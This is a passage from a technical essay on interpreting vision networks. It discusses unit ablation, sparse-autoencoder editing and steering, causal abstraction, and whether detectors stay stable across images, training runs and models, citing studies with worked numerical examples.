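Unit 150, the "airplane" unit, scored 9.0 per cent, which is better than it sounds because a unit counts as active at only 1 per cent of positions. If a concept fills 5 per cent of positions, a unit's score for it can't exceed 20 per cent, even if the unit never fires outside the concept. A threshold on unit 150 also separated the two aeroplane classes in ImageNet from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau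 and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the method, reported that units match concepts better than random directions that carry the same information do.

To find out what these units do, Bau and colleagues set them to zero and measured how well the network could still tell each scene from all the others. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Removing larger groups gave these results:

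| Units set to zero | Ski resort against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern was similar for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent on average. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the effect on new ones, so the drop can't be explained by their having selected the most damaging units. The network clearly uses these units. But their names come from the overlap score, and removing the "snow" unit would have had the same effect if it responded to any smooth white surface.

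Bau and colleagues also edited a network that generates pictures. Setting 20 "tree" units to zero removed more than half of the tree pixels from its pictures of churches. A generator's units activate before the picture exists, so these units don't detect trees, even though their activity has an effect that people can easily name.

Earlier findings by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues seem to conflict with the ski-resort result. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), they scored each unit by how much more it responds to one class than to the rest, then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's loss rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the rise in loss (rank correlation 0.095). In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, removing more selective units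 tended to raise the loss less (−0.428).

Both results may be correct. Averaging explains part of the conflict between them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) points out that the fall in overall accuracy is the average of the falls for each class. If ablating a unit lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points for ski resorts and does not change it for any other class, overall accuracy across 365 classes falls by only 0.08 points. The two studies also measure different properties. A snow detector fires for several kinds of scene, so it can match snow well and still have low class selectivity. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a concept were the ones that mattered to many classes.

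Ablating a unit in a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks didn't need selective units and that learning them sometimes impaired performance. A network that has learned such units may still rely on them.

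The effect of ablating a unit also depends on the replacement value. Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit to its average activation did more damage than setting it to zero, possibly because units fire sparsely. If a unit has an activation of 10 for a tenth of all images and 0 for the rest, its average is 1, so setting it to the average adds a false signal to nine images in ten.

Setting a unit to zero removes its influence on every later unit. Changing one weight is more selective. If the weight from a window detector to a car detector is set to zero, the window detector still affects every other unit it feeds. Changing a weight also alters the rule that the car detector applies to every image, whereas ablation fixes a unit's value. The hand-built curve detectors are an extreme case of changing weights, since Olah's team replaced the rule for a whole family of units.

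### Editing and steering directions

The same experiments are possible with SAE directions, provided the SAE's own errors don't interfere. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, deal with those errors in six steps:

1. Encode a layer's activations x as a list of direction strengths z, and rebuild them as x̂.
2. Record the error, e = x − x̂.
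3. Change the strength of the chosen direction, which gives a new list z′.
4. Rebuild the activations from z′.
5. Add the error e back.
6. Run the rest of the system and compare its output with the original output.

The edited activations are

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

so everything the SAE failed to capture stays as it was. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "blue feathers" direction in CLIP for a photograph of a blue jay, the predicted species became Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. When they suppressed a "sand" direction in DINOv2 throughout a picture, the patches of sand became "earth, ground" and "water", and the labels of the other patches hardly changed.

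These changes are what we would expect if the names were right, but the evidence consists of examples, with no success rate. The researchers also trained the final classifiers themselves on top of existing networks, so the edits show which information those classifiers use. CLIP or DINOv2 might use the same directions differently.

Sharma compared image edits with direction edits for the same eight aircraft directions. The table gives the fall in the score for the correct class and the share of answers that changed:

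| Change | Fall in score | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the 3 × 3 block around the most active position | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 × 3 block | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the direction to zero at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Set a random direction to zero at all 49 positions | 0.000 | 0% |

The regions where these directions are active strongly affect the classifier's output, but each direction accounts for very little of that effect. This resembles a graph in which γ is small and δ is large. Blurring a block affects every direction active there, and an SAE may also split one property, such as cabin windows, among several directions. Suppressing a chosen direction still had more effect than suppressing a random one, so the chosen directions do contribute to the output. The eight examples were hand-picked from one network, so they can't establish how common this pattern is.

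Researchers can also add a direction where nothing in the picture calls for it. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, gave a plain white image to a system that combines a vision network with a language model. They added an SAE direction d to the vision network's activations h at every position j,

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha d$$

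where α sets the strength, and asked the language model what it saw. To test the description, they generated pictures from it and checked whether these excited the direction more than random photographs did. A score of 0.5 means no better than chance. In Gemma 3, descriptions from steering alone scored 0.675. Descriptions based on the five photographs that most excited the direction, with its active regions highlighted, scored 0.791, and a combination of both methods scored 0.838. Steering with random vectors of the same length did much worse on all the measures, so the descriptions do depend on the direction.

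Steering seems most useful for avoiding descriptions of things that merely accompany what a direction detects. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 directions for which descriptions from steering and from highlighted photographs differed most in how well they matched the active regions. For 125 of these, the description from photographs named an animal where the one from steering named a background. One direction was described as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from the photographs but as a cluster of thin branches with dark berries from steering. Hiding the inactive parts of the photographs reduced the number from 125 to 23, so much of the problem came from how the photographs were presented.

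Steering alone may score low because the SAE's encoder weights determine when a direction fires, while steering adds the corresponding column of the decoder weights. The training loss does not force the two to match. The language model therefore describes what the added vector produces in later layers, which can differ from what makes the direction fire.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) decode edited activations back into a picture to show the effect of the edit. The photographs that most strongly activated one direction suggested that it might detect pale tail feathers, flight or a raised tail. Strengthening the direction turned the tail white. Gu and colleagues then had GPT-5.6-Terra predict which of two new photographs would activate a direction more. With DINOv3 and photographs of birds, adding the decoded edits to examples of high and low activation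 raised its accuracy from 73.0 to 74.8 per cent. Accuracy improved in seven of eight combinations of network and dataset, but always by less than two percentage points.

The edits changed the target's activation the intended way in only 64.4 per cent of cases for directions in individual patches, and in 87.0 per cent for directions in the class token, a vector that summarises the whole image. So a decoded picture can suggest what a direction means, but it needs checking against the direction's actual response.

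### Interchange interventions on a two-part object

Ablation and steering insert values that the experimenter chose. An *interchange intervention* inserts a value that the network itself produced for another image. A made-up network that recognises cars from wheels and windows shows how it works. Let w be 1 if the picture contains a wheel and n be 1 if it contains a window, and 0 otherwise. Two units in the middle of the network mix the parts, and the output combines the units:

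$$u_1 = 2w + n, \qquad u_2 = w + 2n, \qquad \text{car} = \max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{3}(u_1 + u_2) - 1\right)$$

The hypothesis about this network is a simpler, *high-level* model with three variables, wheel, window and car, where car is 1 if both parts are present and 0 otherwise. The test has five steps:

1. Run the network on a base image that shows only a window. The units have activations of 1 and 2, and the output is 0.
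2. Run it on a source image that shows only a wheel. The units have activations of 2 and 1, and the output is again 0.
3. Return to the base image and replace its wheel component with that of the source. A wheel adds 2 to the first unit and 1 to the second, so the units become 3 and 3.
4. Let the rest of the network run. The output is 6/3 − 1 = 1.
5. Make the same change in the high-level model by setting wheel to 1 and keeping window at 1. The model also gives 1.

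Neither picture contains a car, but the model correctly predicts that the combination produces the answer "car". Other pairs of images test the rest of the model. The last column shows what happens if the experimenter swaps the first unit instead of the wheel component:

| Base image | Source image | High-level model | Wheel component swapped | First unit swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window only | Wheel only | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
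| Both parts | Window only | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Wheel only | Neither part | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither part | Both parts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither unit alone plays the part of "wheel", but the combination (2u₁ − u₂)/3 does, because it always equals w. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call such a change of variables a translation. The high-level model is a *causal abstraction* of the network if, for every permitted edit i,

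$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here L is the network and H is the high-level model. The function τ converts the network's activations into values of the model's variables, and ω converts an edit to the network into an edit to the model. Running the edited network and converting its activations with τ must give the same result as converting the edit with ω and running the edited model.

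Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, as when both pairs match or neither does. They proposed that the network first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. No grouping of the network's units fit this model, but they found variables that did by rotating a hidden layer's activation space.

### Content inherited from a high-level variable

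Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to explain how an internal state gets its content. Following Harding, they require that the state carry information about a property, that the system use this information for its task, and that the state be able to misrepresent the property. If the inputs and outputs of a high-level model already have contents, the variables between them get their contents from their causal roles. A state in the network that plays the same role as one of these variables then has the same content. In the car example, the combination (2u₁ − u₂)/3 would represent that a wheel is present.

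This approach combines evidence about a state's causes with evidence about its effects, as Shea's theory does. It also explains how a direction spread over many units can be a single vehicle. But the experiment doesn't establish that the variable is "wheel". If every source image with a wheel also contained a dark disc, the swaps would give the same results for a variable called "dark disc". Researchers still need edited images to tell the two apart.

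The possibility of error brings back the disjunction problem. If a dinner plate under a window makes the network answer "car", a rival model with a variable for "wheel or plate" would describe the network without error. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a simpler model may still explain more, especially if the larger system treats the wrong answer as something to correct. That seems a good reason to prefer "wheel", but it depends on judgements about explanation as well as on the results of the swaps.

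### Backup routes, unnatural states and rival models

An ablation without an effect is weak evidence that a detector does nothing. Suppose the score for "car" is the larger of two activations, both equal to 1. Setting either unit to zero leaves the score at 1, and only removing both lowers it to 0. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that such redundancy can make single-unit ablations misleading, and reports that removing several units together gave some evidence that selective units are useful. Testing groups helps, but a layer of 512 units contains 130,816 pairs, so researchers can try only a few of the possible combinations. Redundancy is less of a problem when an ablation does have an effect, because the remaining units didn't fully compensate.

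A large effect can also mislead because the edit may put the network into a state no photograph would produce. Gu and colleagues saw this when they steered a class-token direction by following its gradient directly. Above a strength of about 1 per cent of the size of the patch activations, the decoded pictures collapsed and the target's response weakened. Combining SAE directions kept the response rising over a wider range of strengths. Interchange interventions reduce the risk because each inserted value occurs for a real image, but the combination of values may still be new. In the car network, swapping the first unit's value between a picture of both parts and a picture of a window gives activations of 1 and 3, which correspond to −1/3 of a wheel and 5/3 of a window.

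The most general objection is that more than one high-level model can fit the same network. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025) about networks that solve a task, are large enough and lose little information between layers. According to the theorem, every algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of every such network if translations can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter and colleagues found these translations very hard to learn in their experiments. Many researchers allow only linear translations, like the one in the car example, but nobody has shown that networks must store every variable linearly.

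Even if only linear translations are allowed, more than one explanation can pass the same tests. In the car network, (u₁ + u₂)/3 equals w + n, so a model that adds up the evidence for parts and subtracts 1 passes every swap in the table, just as "wheel and window" does. The two can be distinguished with a very clear wheel and no window, an input that could set off the earlier car detector. With w = 2 and n = 0, the output is 1, as the adding model predicts but "wheel and window" doesn't. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that a good computational explanation should predict behaviour beyond the inputs used to find it. This is a demanding standard for vision, where a proposed name for a detector has usually been checked on a single collection of photographs.

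Each intervention supports a different kind of claim:

| Intervention | What a clear effect supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Covering or blurring a region | Something in the region affects the activation in this image | Which property is responsible, and whether the cover itself had an effect |
| Inserting patches into a blank image | These patches are enough to excite the detector | Which property matters, and whether other patches would work as well |
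| Changing one property with a generator or renderer | The property belongs to the causal referent in the scenes tested | Hidden side effects of the edit, and other scenes |
| Ablating a unit or direction | Later layers use its activation | What makes it fire |
| Ablating a group | The network relies on something in the group | Which members matter, and what makes them fire |
| Changing one weight | That connection affects the output | What the earlier unit detects |
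| Steering a direction | Later layers can respond to it in a particular way | Whether they do so at ordinary strengths, and what makes it fire |
| Interchange intervention | The state plays the role of a variable in a high-level model | The right name for the variable, and whether another model predicts new cases better |

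## Stability across inputs, training runs and models

The interventions described so far each used one network, with one set of weights, and one collection of images. A researcher who concludes that unit 4b:409 detects dog heads may expect that label to be correct for drawings as well as photographs, for the same network after further training, and for a new network trained from scratch. The label can be correct in any one of these cases and wrong in the others.

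Let θ stand for all the weights of a network, so that a unit's activation for an image I is a = f_θ(I). A detector is *stable across inputs* if it keeps its causal referent on new kinds of image while θ stays fixed. It is *stable under training* if it keeps that referent when further training changes θ. It is *stable across networks* if a separately trained network, started from different random weights, contains a detector with the same referent. Channel 409 of the second network has no special connection with channel 409 of the first, so researchers who compare networks must first decide which detectors to pair.

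The claim "this unit detects P" is about a single function f_θ, so it requires stability only across inputs, within the range of images the speaker has in mind. The function stays the same when the images change, but a description that predicts the unit's activation on photographs may not predict it on other kinds of images. For example, the person detector in InceptionV1 barely responds to drawn faces, though "detects photographed faces" would still describe it well.

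The claim that 4b:409 detects dog heads doesn't depend on the other two kinds of stability, under further training and across networks. If further training turned the unit into a wheel detector, "dog head" would still have been the right name for it under the old weights. The name would also be right if no other network had such a unit. Stability under training matters to anyone who wants to keep using a list of unit names after updating the network, and stability across networks matters for general claims, such as that networks trained on photographs tend to learn dog-head detectors.

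### New images and further training

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, studied CLIP both on new images and after further training. They trained an SAE with 49,152 directions on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs, then collected the images from other datasets that most strongly activated the same directions. When a dataset contained the concept a direction had responded to in ImageNet, the images that activated it most usually showed that concept too. For instance, one direction responded to the hen in each of two pictures with different backgrounds.

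When a dataset lacked the concept, the direction fired weakly, or the images that activated it most shared nothing the researchers could name. These datasets are the harder test, because some directions still responded to something in the images that the names taken from ImageNet don't describe.

To study adaptation, the researchers used MaPLe, a method that adds a few learned vectors to CLIP's inputs and early layers, trains them on a handful of examples per class, and leaves CLIP's own weights alone. For each class, they counted which SAE directions were most active before and after. The table gives the average number per class for three of the eleven tasks:

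| Task | Active before and after | Only before | Only after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| Satellite images | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

For flowers, accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points while the list of active directions hardly changed. The researchers conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing detectors to new classes. Only the satellite images, which differ most from ordinary photographs, activated many previously inactive directions.

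If that is right, adaptation mostly preserves what activates a detector but changes how its activation affects the output. The detector's causal referent would then be stable, though on a theory such as Shea's its content might still shift.

This is a mild test, though, because it doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights themselves. Lim and colleagues leave that for later work. The same direction could also stay active for a class while its cause changed. Again, let s be 1 if a picture contains a snout and 0 otherwise, and let f be the same for fur. Suppose that adaptation changes a made-up detector from a = s + 0.1f to a = 0.4s + f. Its activation rises from 1.1 to 1.4 for photographs with both a snout and fur, and stays at 0 for those with neither. The detector would look unchanged in a list of the most active directions, although its main cause had changed from snouts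 to fur.

### The universality claim

Researchers widely accept that the first layer of almost any network trained on photographs learns similar filters for edges and stripes. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed that this holds much more generally: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They also reported that a couple of low-level detectors form in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

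They call this evidence "anecdotal" and say that these detectors might be the exception. But the networks trained on scenes show that ImageNet's list of classes isn't what produces the detectors. ImageNet's many dog breeds are an obvious explanation for the dog-head detectors, though.

Earlier work also studied what Yixuan Li and colleagues called convergent learning in 2015. Olah and colleagues cite research showing that separately trained networks can develop highly correlated units, but they don't regard it as decisive, because a detector of fur texture in one network could correlate highly with a detector of dogs' bodies in another even though they detect different things.

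A made-up collection of 1,000 image patches shows how high the correlation can get. Suppose 200 patches contain a furry dog's body, 10 a smooth-coated one, 10 some other furry thing such as a rug, and 780 none of these. A perfect fur detector and a perfect body detector each fire at 210 patches, and the correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{200 \times 780 - 10 \times 10}{210 \times 790} \approx 0.94$$

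The two detectors respond differently to every rug and every smooth-coated dog. Those 20 patches are the only ones that distinguish the two things detected, and they barely affect the correlation between the detectors' responses.

Olah and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which researchers work out what a detector responds to in several networks and then check that the same pattern of weights produces that response in each. Curve detectors would be the natural place to start, because researchers can show the same drawn curves to any network.

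The essay also suggests that the strongest evidence would be a property first noticed in artificial networks and later found in animal brains. It reports that some neuroscientists thought high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. Cells in the mouse visual cortex that respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency seem to fit. They only loosely confirm a prediction, since the essay named no animal, brain area or test. The problem of fur and bodies also applies here, because a cell that responds to a change of texture and a unit that responds to a change of spatial frequency would both fire where a hedge meets a plain wall. It would be better to compare their responses to artificial images in which only the frequency changes. Shared training data can't explain the resemblance, though, because mice don't learn to see from ImageNet.

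### Pairing detectors by their activity

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) carried out a broader search, in eight vision networks. Five of them process existing images and had learned in different ways (from class labels, from captions or from images alone), and the other three generate images. The method produces 1,600 pictures with a generator and passes them through a second network. It then stretches the grids of activations to the same size and computes the correlation between every unit u in one network and every unit v in the other:

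$$r(u,v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{(u_t - \bar{u})(v_t - \bar{v})}{\sigma_u\, \sigma_v}$$

Here t runs over all positions in all the pictures, ū and v̄ are the averages of u and v, and σ_u and σ_v are their standard deviations. The method keeps a pair if each unit is among the other's five best matches. It typically finds around 50 concepts that all the compared networks share. For pictures of the tench, for example, these concepts include the fish, the person's head and hand, outlines and shading.

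A high correlation between two units doesn't show what they both respond to, as with fur and bodies, but the generator can be used as a partial check. One pair of units might have been detecting either hats or the colour red, and when the researchers searched for generated pictures that excited both, the results pointed to red. This method is feature visualisation with a strong constraint, so some of what the pictures showed could have come from the generator rather than the units.

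How common such units are depends on the size of the networks. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* matched pairs of vision models with up to 5 billion parameters and found that the number of shared units R grows with the total number of units x as

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad 0.5 \lesssim \alpha \lesssim 0.7$$

With α = 0.6, ten times as many units give about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by 60 per cent. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, so the trend isn't a by-product of searching through more units. The paper attributes it to superposition: a unit that detects one important property will have a counterpart in other networks, but a unit that mixes several properties will mix them differently in each network. If so, a unit without a counterpart may still be a combination of directions that have counterparts.

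Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for shared directions by training one SAE on three networks at once: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each step encodes the activations of one randomly chosen network i as a sparse list z and uses the list to rebuild the activations A of all three:

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \left\lVert A^{(j)} - z^{(i)} D^{(j)} \right\rVert$$

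D^(j) holds the SAE's directions for network j, so entry 500 of the list, for example, corresponds to one direction in each of the three networks. Training pushes these directions to activate together.

More than 1,000 of the 6,144 entries fired about equally often in all three networks, but not necessarily for the same images. On average, only 27 per cent of an entry's firings in DINOv2 coincided with firings in both other networks, compared with 34 per cent for SigLIP and 33 per cent for the ImageNet transformer. For roughly the hundred most important entries, the figure was 50 to 80 per cent. Thasarathan and colleagues also report that entries whose firings coincide more often across the networks matter more for rebuilding the activations (correlation 0.63). Part of this correlation probably arises because an entry that fires more often tends to score higher on both measures.

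Some entries fired only in DINOv2, including ones for converging perspective lines and for tilted scenes. The shared entries may also respond to different things in different networks. One of them fired on brown grass in photographs, but when the researchers optimised an image for it in each network separately, some of the images contained birds as well as grass. Olah's team warned about this kind of mismatch, and it occurred here even though the method was designed to align the networks.

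The shared SAE also found directions that ordinary SAEs don't. Only 23 per cent of its directions for SigLIP, 26 per cent for DINOv2 and 38 per cent for the ImageNet transformer had a reasonably close match (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in an SAE trained on that network alone. Training on three networks may have uncovered directions that ordinary SAEs miss, or it may have imposed directions that suit all three networks but aren't natural to any of them. The comparison is hard to interpret because two ordinary SAEs trained on the same network also differ in the directions they find.

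### SAE dictionaries that change between runs

Units are part of the network itself, but SAE directions come from a second round of training that starts from its own random weights. The directions can therefore differ between training runs even when the network, images and settings stay the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 directions, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their directions.

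Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured the problem in vision models. Their score pairs each direction d_i in one SAE with one in the other, choosing the pairing π that makes the average cosine similarity as high as possible:

$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

On DINOv2, TopK SAEs scored 0.542 and SAEs with the basic activity penalty scored 0.710. Fel and colleagues take a score of about 0.5 to mean that half the directions reappear in a new training run and unrelated ones replace the rest. But the average would also be about 0.5 if every direction had turned by about 60 degrees, so the score doesn't show how many of the directions' names would still apply after a new run.

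Their remedy is to tie the directions to the data. They summarise the network's activations as 32,000 typical examples, the rows of a matrix C, and require every direction to be close to a weighted average of these:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The weights in each row of W are non-negative and sum to one, and Λ allows small deviations. This archetypal SAE reached a stability of 0.927 and reconstructed the activations about as well as the TopK SAE.

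The gain may have little to do with the constraint. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that every archetypal run starts with the same directions, taken straight from C, whereas ordinary SAEs start from different random ones. The stability score therefore begins at its maximum, before any training. They repeated the comparison on DINOv2's activations for photographs of rabbits, with distance defined as one minus the stability score:

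| SAE | Starting directions | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.433 |
| Archetypal | Shared | 0.243 |
| TopK | Shared | 0.068 |

An ordinary SAE started the same way was the most stable of the three. On a language model, Brzozowski and Chung also started archetypal SAEs from different random directions. The runs moved closer together during training but ended about twice as far apart as ordinary TopK runs. The vision test used one class of images and one group of settings, so the constraint could still help with other images or settings. Even so, the 0.927 is not evidence that independent runs arrive at the same directions. If they did, that would suggest that the directions belong to the network.

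Other remedies change how the SAE computes its activations. *Aligned Training* (2026), by the same two researchers, ties each direction's encoder weights to its decoder weights and reports better agreement between runs for two SAE designs. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, drop the encoder altogether. An ordinary SAE calculates the strengths of its directions in one quick step. Their method instead solves a small optimisation problem for each set of activations x, where b is a bias:

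$$z = \arg\min_{z \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dz - b \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

It then adjusts the directions in D to fit those strengths, and penalises nearly identical directions that fire together. Across two vision and two language models, the directions from different runs had an average similarity of 0.84. That is 17.6 per cent higher than the average of six other SAE designs, but only 1.9 per cent higher than the best. On CLIP, about 9,000 of some 12,000 directions had close counterparts in other runs, compared with 4,000 for a basic SAE.

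In tests on artificial data with known directions, Choi and colleagues found that SAEs that agreed more between runs also tended to recover more of the true directions (correlation 0.90). But runs can agree and all be wrong. If describing a dog and a car as a cat lowers an SAE's penalty, it does so in every run, so every run could learn the same mistake. The directions an SAE learns also depend on how many it has. With four times as many, a single "golden retriever" direction was replaced by six, for things such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Two dictionaries may therefore both be reproducible even though they divide the retriever differently.

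Some of the disagreement may also be harmless. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2. Most directions reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Although the individual directions in this unstable group differed between runs, together they occupied much the same region of activation space each time. They also had little effect on the model's predictions. Nobody seems to have run the same analysis on a vision model. Curve orientation would be a good test case, because InceptionV1 may represent it as one continuous structure.

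### Agreement and content

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, the representations in whole layers become more alike as models grow larger and more capable, even between image and text models, because all the models are approximating the same underlying reality. Landau and Keren (2026) examine the hypothesis philosophically in *The Concept of Representation in ML*.

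The evidence compares how each network f arranges the same inputs. For every pair of inputs it computes a similarity, such as

$$K_f(x_i, x_j) = f(x_i) \cdot f(x_j)$$

and then checks whether pairs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. This measure ignores individual detectors. Suppose one network gives a dog the activations (1, 0) and a bus (0, 1), and another gives them (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). In both, the similarity is 1 between a picture and itself and 0 between the dog and the bus, so the two agree perfectly. But the first network has a unit for dogs and a unit for buses, while the second has a unit that responds equally to both. Agreement of this kind therefore can't show that networks share any particular unit, though it may show that they share directions.

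Similarity between models can also arise by chance. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental similarity. Searching more units for a match has the same effect. With 100 test images, the best match for a given unit among 500 units of pure noise will typically have a correlation of about 0.3, and among 50,000 it will be about 0.4. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, many of the reported effects disappeared, leaving a more modest, local agreement that they call "Aristotelian".

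Landau and Keren's own objection, the disjunction problem again, would stand even if the agreement were perfect. If two networks each have a detector that fires for dogs and some foxes, their agreement fits either "dog" or "dog or fox" as the content, and agreement from more networks wouldn't show which is right. Landau and Keren argue that to settle the content, researchers need to identify the states that carry it, find out how these contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace their causal role inside the model, which is the same work a single network requires.

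The argument is convincing about content, and much of it applies to causal referents too, since matching activations don't show which property caused them. But if networks with different random starts and designs all learn a detector with the same responses, those responses are unlikely to be an accident of one set of weights. They could still come from something the training images have in common. Networks trained on photographs of dogs on lawns may all respond to lawns, for example, and in an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, even patterns that people can't see carried over from one network to another.
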